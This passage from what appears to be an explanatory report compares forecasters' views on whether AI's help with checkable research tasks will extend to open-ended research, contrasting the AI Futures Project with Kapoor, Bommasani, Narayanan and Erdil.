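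All of these forecasts are compatible with AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters disagree about whether AI's current help with well-specified work will soon extend to the rest of research, including choosing what to study and judging open-ended results. The AI Futures Project's dates require this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that success on checkable tasks carries over so readily, and Erdil's median of 2040 leaves more than a decade for the remaining work. In the terms of Cunningham and colleagues, the forecasters disagree about whether research effort will respond more strongly to each further gain in capability, or less strongly once AI has taken over the work that is easiest to check.
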